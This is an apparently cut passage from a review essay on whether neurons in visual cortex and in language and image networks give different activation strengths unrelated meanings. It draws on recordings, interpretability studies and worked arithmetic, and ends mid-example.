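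Jun and colleagues show that a cell can switch between two levels of activity, with a low range of counts for one pattern and a high range for the other. Their results don't show how often cells have such levels, because they analysed only cases in which the cell's average counts for the two patterns were already well apart. Switching also doesn't clearly support the range view, because the levels come from the cell's ordinary preference for one pattern over the other, and a third pattern could produce either level.

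A cell's tuning can also change over time. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same cells in monkeys carry information about what a face looks like and whether it is familiar, at different times. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* describes another study of monkeys, in which face cells began with a general code that helps to detect faces among other objects. Within 20 milliseconds, they switched to one that helps to tell faces apart, and some features that had raised a cell's firing rate now lowered it. Even an observer who knew such a cell's tuning perfectly could not interpret its firing rate without knowing how long ago the face appeared.

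## Neurons that signal one feature above their resting level and another below it

A cell that fires steadily at rest can respond to an image by speeding up or slowing down. Neuroscientists have mostly looked for the stimulus that makes a cell fire fastest, much as researchers label artificial neurons by their strongest activations. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, also looked for the images that slow a cell down the most. They report that many cells in the visual cortex have what they call dual-feature selectivity, where one visual feature raises the firing rate above its resting level and a different feature lowers it below that level. This is the closest known biological case of a neuron whose strong and weak responses mean different things.

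### Screening a million images for each cell

Karantzas and colleagues used recordings of 453 cells in macaque V1, the primary visual cortex, and 394 cells in macaque V4, a later area that responds to shape, texture and colour. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each. Each session included between 7,500 and 15,000 different images, which is still a tiny sample of what a cell might respond to.

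The researchers built a "digital twin" of each cell, a model that predicts the cell's response to any image. Each twin combines an image network, already trained to classify photographs, with a final stage fitted to that one cell. They kept only the cells whose average responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. In V1, 443 cells passed, but only 205 passed in V4, where tuning is more complex.

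They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked the images that activated each cell most and least. All the images had the same overall contrast within the part of the scene that the cells respond to, so an image could not rank last just because it was faint. Karantzas and colleagues concede that this control is imperfect, because a cell's effective contrast also depends on how the light and dark areas are arranged.

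Some cells barely respond to most images and fire strongly for a few, which gives their responses a high skewness. Karantzas and colleagues called a cell sparse if its skewness was above 2, the value for an exponential distribution, and non-sparse if it was below. In the preprint, posted under the same title (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2025), they call this cut-off "inherently arbitrary". In the final version, they say that skewness varies continuously from cell to cell and that the main findings don't depend on the exact cut-off. The cut-off matters because the results on suppression cover only non-sparse cells, though these are the majority (315 of the V1 cells and 168 of the V4 cells).

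### Why the cell needs a resting rate

Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes per second when the screen is grey. Feature A raises that rate by up to 30 spikes per second, and feature B lowers it by up to 15.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |

The cell needs a resting rate above zero to signal B by itself, because B lowers its firing rate and a rate can't go below zero. If the same cell were silent at rest, an observer could detect B only when A was also present, as a drop from 30 to 15.

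The recordings fit this explanation. Cells with higher resting rates tended to have less skewed responses, and their responses to photographs were spread above and below the resting rate. The twins could also predict which test image would produce one of a non-sparse cell's weakest responses. For sparse cells, these predictions were little better than chance, since most images left those cells close to their resting level.

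Even in a cell with a substantial resting rate, suppression is hard to detect in one brief response. The researchers counted V4 spikes over 100 milliseconds. In that time, the imagined cell would fire an average of 2 spikes at rest and 0.5 when B was present. With typical spike-count noise, the separation (d′) is only about 1.3. Averaging 25 presentations of the same image raises it to about 6.7. The researchers repeated their test images 20 to 50 times, so they could detect suppression much more clearly than a downstream cell could from a single presentation.

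### Two ends of a continuous axis

Karantzas and colleagues tested whether the least activating images had anything in common using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of image similarity. For each non-sparse cell, they compared the ten most activating images with one another and with random images, then did the same for the ten least activating. The images within each set were more alike than expected by chance, and to a similar degree in both sets. The above-chance similarity held for both sets in all the V4 cells. Of the 315 V1 cells, it held for the most activating images in 293 and for the least activating in 281.

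Some coherence among the least activating images is to be expected, because a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels responds least to the negative of its most activating pattern, with light and dark exchanged. The researchers therefore simulated two textbook kinds of V1 cell. The least activating images for a simulated simple cell had the same orientation as the most activating ones, but their bands of light and dark were shifted. A simulated complex cell responds to an edge wherever the light and dark fall, and its least activating images had nothing in common. The real cells matched neither model, because their least activating images also differed from the most activating ones in orientation, texture and fineness of detail. In V4, a cell might respond most to one arrangement of contours and least to another, or be excited by one combination of colours and suppressed by another.

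Next, they tested how V4 responses vary between these extremes. They computed how similar each of about 200,000 images was to a cell's least activating image and to its most activating one, then fitted a linear formula that predicted the cell's activity from these two similarities.

| Images used as reference points | Variance explained, non-sparse V4 cells | Variance explained, sparse V4 cells |
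|---|---|---|
| Most and least activating | 23% | 13% |
| Random | 4% | 2% |

Replacing either of the two reference images with a random one made the predictions worse for non-sparse cells, but for sparse cells only replacing the most activating image did. In many non-sparse cells, the average response rose smoothly as images went from resembling the suppressive feature to resembling the preferred one.

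This pattern supports only a limited form of the range view. A very high rate indicates one feature and a very low rate indicates another, and the two may be unrelated. But there is no sign of separate activation ranges between them, each with its own concept. In the example, a rate of 35 could mean that A is moderately strong, or that A and B are both strong. A rate of 20 could mean that neither is present or that they cancel out.

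The superposition view describes such a cell well. Its firing rate is a weighted sum of features, with a weight of 30 for A, a weight of −15 for B, and the resting rate as the bias. The degree view also fits if the cell is taken to measure how much more an image resembles A than B, but this is a loose sense of a single theme when A and B have nothing in common.

The evidence for a smooth axis is weaker than it looks on the maps. Each point on a map averages many images, which hides differences between them. The formula leaves 77 percent of the variance unexplained in non-sparse cells, and spiking noise can't be the reason, because the formula predicts the twin's output rather than recorded activity. Either other features also matter, or similarity to two images is a crude measure of the features that do. Karantzas and colleagues tested for coherence only at the extremes, so they could have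 missed a third feature that reliably produced intermediate responses.

They found the same general pattern in recordings of 1,074 cells from mouse V1 and two neighbouring visual areas. Cells with high resting rates again tended to be less sparse, and both the most and the least activating images of non-sparse cells showed coherent features. The features differ between the species, as one would expect from how differently they see.

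### Testing the suppressive images on real cells

The study's biggest limitation is its reliance on the twins. Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge this and give several reasons to trust them. They used only cells whose twins made accurate predictions, and in the recordings, the test images predicted to suppress non-sparse cells usually did. New models trained separately, including a V4 model with a completely different design, gave consistent predictions about which images were extreme. But the recordings used a small set of test images, so they didn't cover the strongest cases the twins had found among the 1.2 million images.

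Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A TALE OF TWO TAILS*, ran the missing experiment in V4. They call the images that suppress a cell "anti-preferred". They trained models of 219 V4 cells and used them to screen 500,000 photographs, keeping the ten that each model ranked highest and the ten it ranked lowest. In later sessions, they showed these photographs to a monkey and recorded the real cells' responses.

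In the median cell, the predicted favourites produced stronger responses than 98.5 percent of randomly chosen photographs. The anti-preferred images produced weaker responses than all but 5.5 percent. They also reduced firing below its level during the blank grey screen that followed, so the cells were responding to something in the pictures, not merely to a lack of detail.

Gondur and colleagues then asked people to predict which of two images would produce the larger response in a model cell. People who first saw examples of both preferred and anti-preferred images did best, while those who saw only one kind did about as well as those who saw none. But for units from the image network ResNet50, preferred images alone were as useful as both kinds together. A description based on the strongest responses therefore leaves out more about a V4 cell than about a ResNet50 unit.

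Anti-preferred features could also let the brain represent more with the same number of cells. A cell that responds clearly to one image in a hundred and otherwise stays silent conveys about 0.08 bits per image. A cell with high, middle and low rates that were equally common and perfectly reliable would convey about 1.6 bits. Real cells are noisy, and frequent firing uses more energy, so the actual advantage must be smaller.

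Gondur and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects from the responses of their model cells. When the network received only the upper part of each cell's responses, it needed 2.5 times as many cells to reach the same accuracy. This shows that the lower part carries useful information about objects, though it doesn't show that later brain areas use it.

If they do, they probably combine the responses of several cells. Karantzas and colleagues found that images that produced the strongest or weakest responses in one cell tended to produce unusually strong or weak responses in others. The pattern also held when they used one monkey's cells to choose the images and predict the responses of another's cells. So many cells seem to draw on a shared set of features, which excite some cells and suppress others. That would help resolve the ambiguous rates in the example, since a cell that responds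 only to A would still signal A when B cancels out its effect in other cells.

### Are the two features opposites?

A cell that fires faster than at rest for leftward motion and slower for rightward motion fits the degree view easily, because both responses concern the direction of motion. A cell that fires faster for a spiral and slower for the colour green would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

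Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between the two features, but they judged this by eye and didn't measure it. In the public reviews of an earlier version of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer objected that it was unclear what the suppressive axes were and how they arose. The researchers replied that this was a direction for future work. In the final version, they list the relationship between the two features as a limitation of the study, and add that their recordings can't show which inhibitory cells produce the suppression.

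Gondur and colleagues tested whether a cell's preferred feature predicts its anti-preferred one. If a rule linked the two, cells that shared a preferred feature should also share an anti-preferred one. This held in a simulated population where every cell preferred one edge orientation and disliked the orientation at right angles to it. For the V4 model cells, they compared images using 34 measures, such as contrast, colours and curves. The cells with the most similar preferred images rarely had the most similar anti-preferred images, and the overlap was hardly greater than when they shuffled the features at random. They conclude that a cell's two features appear to be drawn independently from the same pool, but caution that a larger sample of cells might change the result.

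Rowekamp and Sharpee (*Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, 2025) found more orderly pairs of features. They fitted a two-stage model to recordings from V1, V2 and V4 in macaques and from V1 in cats. Each stage could multiply different parts of its input together, which let them identify several features that excited or suppressed the same cell.

At the first stage, which deals with small patches of the image, the exciting and suppressing features tended to be at right angles in all three macaque areas. A horizontal edge might excite a cell that a vertical edge in the same place suppressed. At the second stage, which combines these patches, the two features usually had similar orientations, but in V4 they tended to have opposite directions of motion. Rowekamp and Sharpee interpret such pairs as mutually exclusive hypotheses about the scene, since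 one object can't move in both directions at once.

Rowekamp and Sharpee found this opposition between directions only in V4, but the recordings from the other macaque areas couldn't have revealed it. The V4 experiment used natural films, while the V1 and V2 experiments used sequences with little or no natural motion. When they simulated a direction-selective cell's responses to the V1 and V2 stimuli, their method failed to recover the cell's preferred direction.

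Still photographs can't reveal a preference for motion either, which may explain part of the disagreement with Gondur and colleagues. Rowekamp and Sharpee also compared simple components inside a model of the cell, whereas Gondur and colleagues compared whole images that drove the response to its extremes. A cell could respond in opposite directions to simple components, such as horizontal and vertical edges, and still have two complex features that look unrelated. The case for unrelated meanings is therefore strongest for complex features in V4, and weaker for simple properties such as orientation and motion.

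### Language-model neurons with negative activations

Artificial neurons with a ReLU rarely behave like these V4 cells, because the ReLU usually cuts off the suppressed end of the neuron's response. Gondur and colleagues found that, after the ReLU, units in ResNet50 had a median skewness of 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late layer, compared with 0.87 for their V4 cells. Most current language models, however, use smoother functions that let some negative values through.

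GELU, a common nonlinearity, turns a total of −1 into an activation of about −0.16 and never goes below about −0.17. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers blocked only the negative totals entering the nonlinearity in a small group of neurons. The models' predictions and handling of grammar worsened far more than in control experiments, and early layers were especially important. The models therefore use the negative side in at least some neurons, which is evidence that these small values aren't just a side effect of a function engineers chose because it makes training easier. The experiment doesn't show that the negative side represents one particular concept.

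In many newer models, negative activations can be as large as positive ones. The MLP neurons of Llama and OLMo are gated, which means that each one multiplies two quantities. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula as

a = Swish(g) · u

The gate g and the linear input u are different weighted sums of the same residual stream values. Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Google's Gemma models use GELU instead, which has a similar effect.

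| Gate g | Linear input u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

When the gate is open (g is well above zero), the activation is close to g times u, and its sign depends on u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use this to treat each gated neuron as two features, one for strong positive activations and one for strong negative ones. The reason is easiest to see from an identity:

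g·u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

With the gate open, the activation is strongly positive when u + g is large and strongly negative when u − g is far below zero. Both u + g and u − g are weighted sums of the input. If u has weights w and g has weights v, then u + g has weights w + v and u − g has weights w − v.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these two directions are nearly at right angles, so an input can match one without matching or opposing the other. They attribute this to w and v being nearly at right angles. But w and v also need similar lengths, because the overlap (w + v)·(w − v) equals |w|² − |v|². When that difference is small, the arithmetic doesn't require the positive and negative meanings to be related. For example, the neuron could respond positively to legal language and negatively to recipes.

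The two meanings can be unrelated in the input, but they have opposite effects on the neuron's output, because a negative activation subtracts the same pattern from the residual stream that a positive one adds. If adding the pattern makes certain next words more likely, the direct effect of subtracting it is to make them less likely.

Evidence that both signs matter comes from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few learned features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of these features closely match a single neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a transcoder of about 262,000 features, a matched neuron typically had two features, one for each sign. This confirms that both signs contribute to the layer's output. It is weaker evidence that the two signs have different meanings. A transcoder feature can't be negative,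 so the transcoder would need two features to copy any neuron that takes both signs.

Even after the signs are separated, each half of a neuron's range can still have more than one meaning across activation strengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily the texts that activate one unit can be distinguished from those that activate others. On the strongest activations, sign-split neurons did about as well as transcoder features. On texts drawn from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores, and a neuron's activations across this wider range formed several coherent groups.

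Some weak activations don't come from the kind of input their sign suggests. In the table, −0.2 occurs when the gate is nearly closed and u is positive, unlike the input that produces −11.8. Values close to zero are therefore weak evidence for either meaning. Similarly, La Rosa and colleagues found that such values in image networks usually received only default labels.

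## Whether unrelated concepts lie at different strengths or share the same ones

When two concepts both produce positive activations in a neuron, only the size of the activation can distinguish them. The range view therefore depends on how much the neuron's activation distributions for unrelated concepts overlap. Haider and colleagues measured this overlap in an appendix to the NeuronLens paper. Other teams have examined which concepts share a neuron's strongest activations.

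### How much the labels overlap

Haider and colleagues compared every pair of labels within each dataset and sorted the results by how much the two distributions overlap. The table gives the percentage of results in each group.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT | Emotions | 56 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
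| BERT | AG-News | 52 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Llama | Emotions | 4 | 20 | 34 | 42 |
| Llama | AG-News | 18 | 26 | 28 | 28 |

The phrase "minimal overlap" in the paper's abstract is a fair description of BERT on DBPedia-14. It is wrong for Llama on Emotions, where ten times as many results fall in the highest group as in the lowest. GPT-2's results on AG-News are spread almost evenly across the four groups, even though the plots of its strongest coordinates on that dataset are the most direct support for the range view.

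Haider and colleagues based the overlap on the AUROC, the probability that a random text with one label has a higher activation than a random text with the other. A value of 0.5 means that the activation doesn't help to tell the labels apart, and a value of 1 means that the distributions don't overlap at all. The appendix doesn't give the formula for turning this into a percentage. The obvious choice, if the label with the higher activations comes first, is

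overlap = 2 × (1 − AUROC)

The appendix also doesn't specify which coordinates the table covers. If it covers all of them, concepts may overlap less on the coordinates that NeuronLens masks, since the plots show more separation for high-ranking coordinates.

Even the 86 percent for BERT is possible when labels share ranges. Suppose the fourteen labels of DBPedia-14 fell into five separate ranges on a coordinate, with three labels in each of four ranges and two in the fifth. Labels in the same range could overlap completely, and the coordinate would still separate 78 of the 91 pairs, or 86 percent.

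### How far apart two concepts need to be

For two bell curves of the same width, the overlap depends only on the separation (d′). The NeuronLens range extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the target concept's mean. The share of the other concept's activations that fall inside it is

Φ(2.5 − d′) − Φ(−2.5 − d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. At a separation of 1, this is Φ(1.5) − Φ(−3.5), or about 93 percent.

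| Separation (d′) | Overlap, from the AUROC | Other concept's activations inside the range | Errors with a cut-off halfway between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 93% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 3% | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 7% | 2% |

An overlap of 25 percent corresponds to a separation of about 1.6, at which the target's range contains 81 percent of the other concept's activations. Range masking can therefore affect four-fifths of the texts it is meant to leave unchanged, even for a pair of labels in the least overlapping group in Haider and colleagues' table. If "overlap" instead means the area that the two curves share, 25 percent corresponds to a separation of 2.3, and the range contains 58 percent of the other concept's activations.

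Keeping many concepts apart also requires a wide range of activation strengths. A concept's mean activation must be 4 standard deviations from its neighbour's to exclude 93 percent of the neighbour's activations, so the means of fourteen concepts would have to span 52 standard deviations.

A near-normal distribution is not evidence of separation between labels, as GPT-2's coordinate 675 showed, and Llama's averages illustrate the same point. On Emotions, where the labels overlap most, the distributions are very close to normal, with an average kurtosis of 3.16 (a normal distribution has 3) and 99.9 percent of coordinates passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. On DBPedia-14, where the labels overlap least, the average kurtosis is 3.99 and only 91 percent of coordinates pass.

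### Whether training on the labels separates them

BERT and GPT-2, which were trained on each dataset's labels, separate those labels better than Llama does on all three datasets. This is true even though Llama's texts included only ones it had already classified correctly, which should have made its labels look more distinct.

Training on the labels could well produce separation, because it rewards a model only for choosing the right label. The model can therefore move the labels' averages apart and discard differences between texts with the same label. But the three models also differ in size and design. BERT separates the labels much better than GPT-2 does, although both were trained on them, and GPT-2 separates them only slightly better than Llama does on AG-News. Researchers would have to measure the same model before and after training to isolate the effect of training.

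Two labels in the Emotions dataset, joy and love, are related concepts. The range view is about unrelated concepts, so heavy overlap in activation strength between joy and love is only weak evidence against it.

For Llama, Haider and colleagues also report results with all the data pooled, and 43 percent of these have an overlap below 25 percent. This share is higher than for any single dataset, so labels from different datasets must be easier to separate than labels from the same one. If the pool consists of the 24 labels in the three datasets above, about 57 percent of the results for pairs from different datasets would have an overlap below 25 percent.

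This gives the range view some support, because "joy" and "company" are less closely related than "joy" and "love". However, the datasets also differ in style, and Llama's prompt contained examples from the dataset it was processing. A coordinate could therefore distinguish emotional messages from encyclopedia entries by format alone.

Even the pooled labels don't cover most of the text a coordinate processes, such as recipes, computer code and legal contracts. Any of these could activate the coordinate in the same range as a labeled concept.

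### Several concepts among the strongest activations

Researchers can also start from the activations and look for the concepts behind them. If unrelated concepts produce a neuron's strongest activations, at least the top of its range doesn't belong to one concept. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) took this approach with 60 random units in each of four language models. The units were MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and SAE features in the other two models.

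PRISM averages a unit's activation over each of many web texts and selects 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent. An embedding model converts these texts into lists of numbers that reflect their content, and k-means sorts them into five clusters. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 texts that activate the unit most in each cluster have in common. PRISM measures how similar the five descriptions are. A score near 1 suggests that the unit has one meaning, and lower scores suggest several.

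The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had listed the neuron as possibly having a single meaning. Kopf and colleagues also had seven people label the clusters for eight units and rate how well the labels fitted together. For one mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL, the people's score was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38.

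Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having Gemini write ten new texts for it and checking whether these activated the unit more than ordinary text did. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Units | Average of the five descriptions | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MLP neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.51 | 0.57 |
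| Gemma 2, SAE features | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Picking the best of five raises the score even for bad descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' descriptions, the descriptions scored 0.52 on average and the best of five scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored clearly higher, so the GPT-2 XL results are informative.

The preprint *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that the five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often almost as different from one another as descriptions picked at random. The neurons could be extremely polysemantic, or many of the descriptions could be wrong, since their average score was 0.52 and wrong descriptions of the same neuron will usually differ.

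PRISM also returns five clusters whether or not the unit has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the descriptions may miss some of a unit's main concepts. *SPICE* (2026), which introduces a similar method for vision models, criticises earlier methods for fixing the number of clusters by hand.

Averaging over a whole text also makes activation strength hard to judge, because a few very strong activations could produce the same high average as many moderate ones. Two clusters with the same average could therefore have quite different activations at individual tokens.

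### The lower ranges are harder to test

In the preprint, Kopf and colleagues also took texts from other parts of the distribution. For GPT-2 XL, the best description scored 0.69 in the lowest quarter of activations, 0.74 in each of the middle two quarters, and 0.85 in the highest. The score for the lowest quarter is barely above the 0.68 they got by clustering random sentences, so at first sight weak activations seem to have little meaning of their own.

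But the test can't fairly assess the range view, because it scores a description by whether the new texts activate the neuron more than ordinary text does. Suppose recipes reliably produced a medium activation and half of all ordinary texts produced less. The description "recipes" would be right, but it would score about 0.5, the same as a random guess. A fairer test would check whether the new texts' activations fall within the range that the description came from.

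In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs behind a neuron's lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest ones, and that the highest-activating inputs don't reliably predict the others. This gives the range view some support, but they propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, which is closer to the superposition view.

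*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) examines how a neuron's groups of related tokens are distributed across segments of its activation. Some groups have higher average activations than others, but the groups overlap across the segments.

### Counting a neuron's meanings

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of meanings vary between neurons. They studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models, using text from web pages and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote explanations of the passages that activated a neuron most, then split them into single conditions such as "activates when there is a comment in code". A clustering algorithm grouped similar conditions, and Liu and colleagues counted each group as one meaning.

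Neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o refine the descriptions over several rounds, based on how well each one predicted the neuron's activations. The final correlations between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

A neuron counted as having five meanings may not have five unrelated ones, because the algorithm groups sentences written by GPT-4o and can count two descriptions of the same pattern as two meanings. One Llama neuron, for example, received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns in general. GPT-4o wrote that "Rolla" activated the neuron most strongly. This fits the degree view, with one specific case at the highest activation strength and more general ones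 at lower strengths. Another neuron's meanings were all about computer code, including comment signs and unfinished snippets.

The most frequently active neurons are also not a representative sample, because a neuron that responds to many things tends to be active more often.

In image networks, the evidence comes from an even narrower slice of the distribution. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, studied convolutional channels in ResNet-50. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations, embedded them with CLIP, and used k-means to sort them into two to five clusters. They then computed an index:

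PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how cleanly the clusters separate, Q̂ measures how well they match the images' category labels, and D̂ measures how clearly a text description fits each cluster. Gupta and Kumar compared each measure with results from randomized data and rescaled it so that 0.5 means chance. A channel at chance on all three would have an index of 0.125.

The index distinguished real channels from randomized ones with an AUROC of 0.987 in the last group of layers and 0.940 in the group before it. Most channels with a high index had two or three clusters. In channel 1680, about 54 percent of the top patches showed columns and other vertical structures, and 46 percent showed foliage and similar textures. Even an activation among the channel's 50 highest therefore gives almost no indication of whether the patch shows columns or foliage.

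The high AUROC figures are less impressive than they look. Gupta and Kumar created randomized data for Ŝ by rotating all of a channel's embeddings together, which preserves every distance between patches and therefore the clusters. The other two measures have sounder comparisons and scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on their own, but neither requires the concepts to be unrelated. A channel that responded to two breeds of dog could also have clusters that match category labels.

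The ranking of channels is also unstable. Rankings based on 30 patches had a correlation of only 0.41 with those based on 50, and changing the text model gave a correlation of 0.21 for the description measure. The clustering always produces at least two clusters, even for a channel with one meaning. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that they may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations.

They also edited images for ten channels with a high index. The activation rose when they replaced the patch at a channel's peak with one from the same cluster, and fell when the new patch came from the other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters matter for the channel's activation. But if both clusters activated the channel equally well by themselves, swapping one for the other should have made little difference. Either the clusters differ in strength, or the channel also depends on whether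 a patch fits the surrounding picture.

### When the shared concept is only a shared word

A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both money and rivers might be responding to the word rather than to two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much this inflates measures of overlap. They recorded MLP neurons at 407 words with at least two distinct meanings, in sentences where experts had marked which meaning applied.

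They compared pairs of sentences that shared both the word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning, or neither. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two sentences with the same word and different meanings had more similar activations than two sentences with different words and the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a fraction of the full range:

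R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of the word itself weakened as the model computed the meaning, but it never disappeared.

About 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word but not a concept. The dataset was made up of ambiguous words, so this figure can't be applied to polysemanticity in general. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for shared words, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 stopped counting as polysemantic. They consider this estimate conservative, but it suggests that most apparent polysemanticity has a cause other than shared words.

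Some SAE features also respond to both meanings of an ambiguous word at similar strength. Depending on the model and layer, this was true of 18 to 36 percent of the features that were active for the word. The result was almost the same for an SAE with four times as many features.

In the same study, Ait Hou and Hwa directly measured separation in MLP neurons. For each word, they calculated the distance in standard deviations between a neuron's mean activations for the two meanings (d′ in the earlier table). In GPT-2, BERT and two other models, fewer than 1 percent of neurons had a d′ above 2 at any layer, and fewer than 2 percent had one above 1.5.

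Some of those few neurons may have passed by chance. The dataset averaged ten sentences per meaning, but some meanings had only five. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3 percent of neurons whose activations were unrelated to the meaning would exceed 2 with five sentences per meaning, compared with about 0.03 percent with ten.

These figures are far lower than those of Haider and colleagues, who found an overlap below 25 percent (a separation above about 1.6) in 23 percent of the GPT-2 results on AG-News. The two studies measured different kinds of unit, and Ait Hou and Hwa set a harder test, because the shared word makes the two distributions overlap more and because they had not trained GPT-2 to label the meanings. Still, money and rivers are at least as unrelated as sports and business, and hardly any neurons activate in separate ranges for the two.

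### How much partial separation helps

A defender of the range view can accept most of this and argue that ranges are useful even if concepts partly overlap, since editing a range can do less harm than editing the whole coordinate.

The overlap table and the erasure results together support this reply. In GPT-2, masking ranges instead of whole coordinates reduced the damage to other labels by 90 percent on DBPedia-14, where 67 percent of the overlap results were in the lowest group. The reduction was 59 percent on AG-News and 57 percent on Emotions, where only 23 and 22 percent of the overlap results were in that group. In Llama, the reduction was 27 percent on both DBPedia-14 and AG-News and 15 percent on Emotions, which again follows the order of the overlap. These are only six comparisons, but they suggest that masking ranges helps more when the labels are more separate.

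The reply is weaker if the aim is to read a concept from a neuron rather than to edit it. For two equally wide bell curves, an activation at the sports mean is e^(d′²/2) times as likely for a sports story as for a business story. This ratio is about 90 when the separation, d′, is 3, but 7.4 when it is 2 and 1.6 when it is 1. At the separations that researchers usually find, one neuron's activation gives some evidence about the concept but is seldom enough to identify it.

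However, many neurons together can distinguish a word's meanings. In another experiment, Ait Hou and Hwa trained a classifier to identify the meanings of 20 ambiguous words from the quarter of GPT-2's MLP neurons that best distinguished them, and it was right 89.8 percent of the time. If these words resemble the 407 in the main experiment, very few of those neurons would have separated two meanings well by themselves, so the classifier must have relied on many small differences in activation, as the population view would predict.

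## Whether networks make use of differences in strength

Even well-separated activation ranges matter only if later computation treats them differently. How hard that is depends on which part of the network takes the neuron's activation as input.

### What a later neuron can pick out

A later ReLU neuron whose only input is x, the activation of the neuron in question, outputs ReLU(wx + b). As x increases, this output can only rise or stay flat if the weight w is positive, and can only fall or stay flat if w is negative, because ReLU never decreases when its input increases. The later neuron can therefore respond only to strong activations or only to weak ones, but it can't respond to an activation of 2 without also responding to 1 or 3.

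The three-neuron sum that picked out the sports range of the imagined neuron can do this. Centred on 2, it becomes

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

| x | First term | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

Between 1 and 2, only the first neuron is active, and the sum rises. The second neuron becomes active at 2, with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the sum falls at the same rate. The third becomes active at 3 and cancels the remaining slope, so the sum stays at zero for all larger x. Two neurons are enough if another ReLU follows, because without the third term the sum is negative above 3 and the next ReLU sets it to zero.

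The arrangement needs only three neurons, but it is easily disrupted. In a real network, the three neurons also receive input from many other neurons. If that input adds 1 to each of their totals, they respond to an activation of 2 as they would to a 3, and the sum is zero. A network would have to keep such interference small compared with the width of the range.

The gated neurons in Llama are more flexible because each one computes Swish(g)·u, where g and u are both weighted sums of its inputs. If g = x − 1 and u = 3 − x, the output is positive only when x is between 1 and 3. A single gated neuron can therefore respond most strongly to a middle range, although its output becomes strongly negative as x rises above 3 instead of returning to zero. The arithmetic allows a language model to use ranges, but training would produce this arrangement only if it reduced the loss.

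### Why the output layer can use ranges for free

The last layer of a classifier doesn't need any of this. It computes a score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. Suppose the scores for three labels depend on x as follows:

A: −x  B: 0.5  C: x

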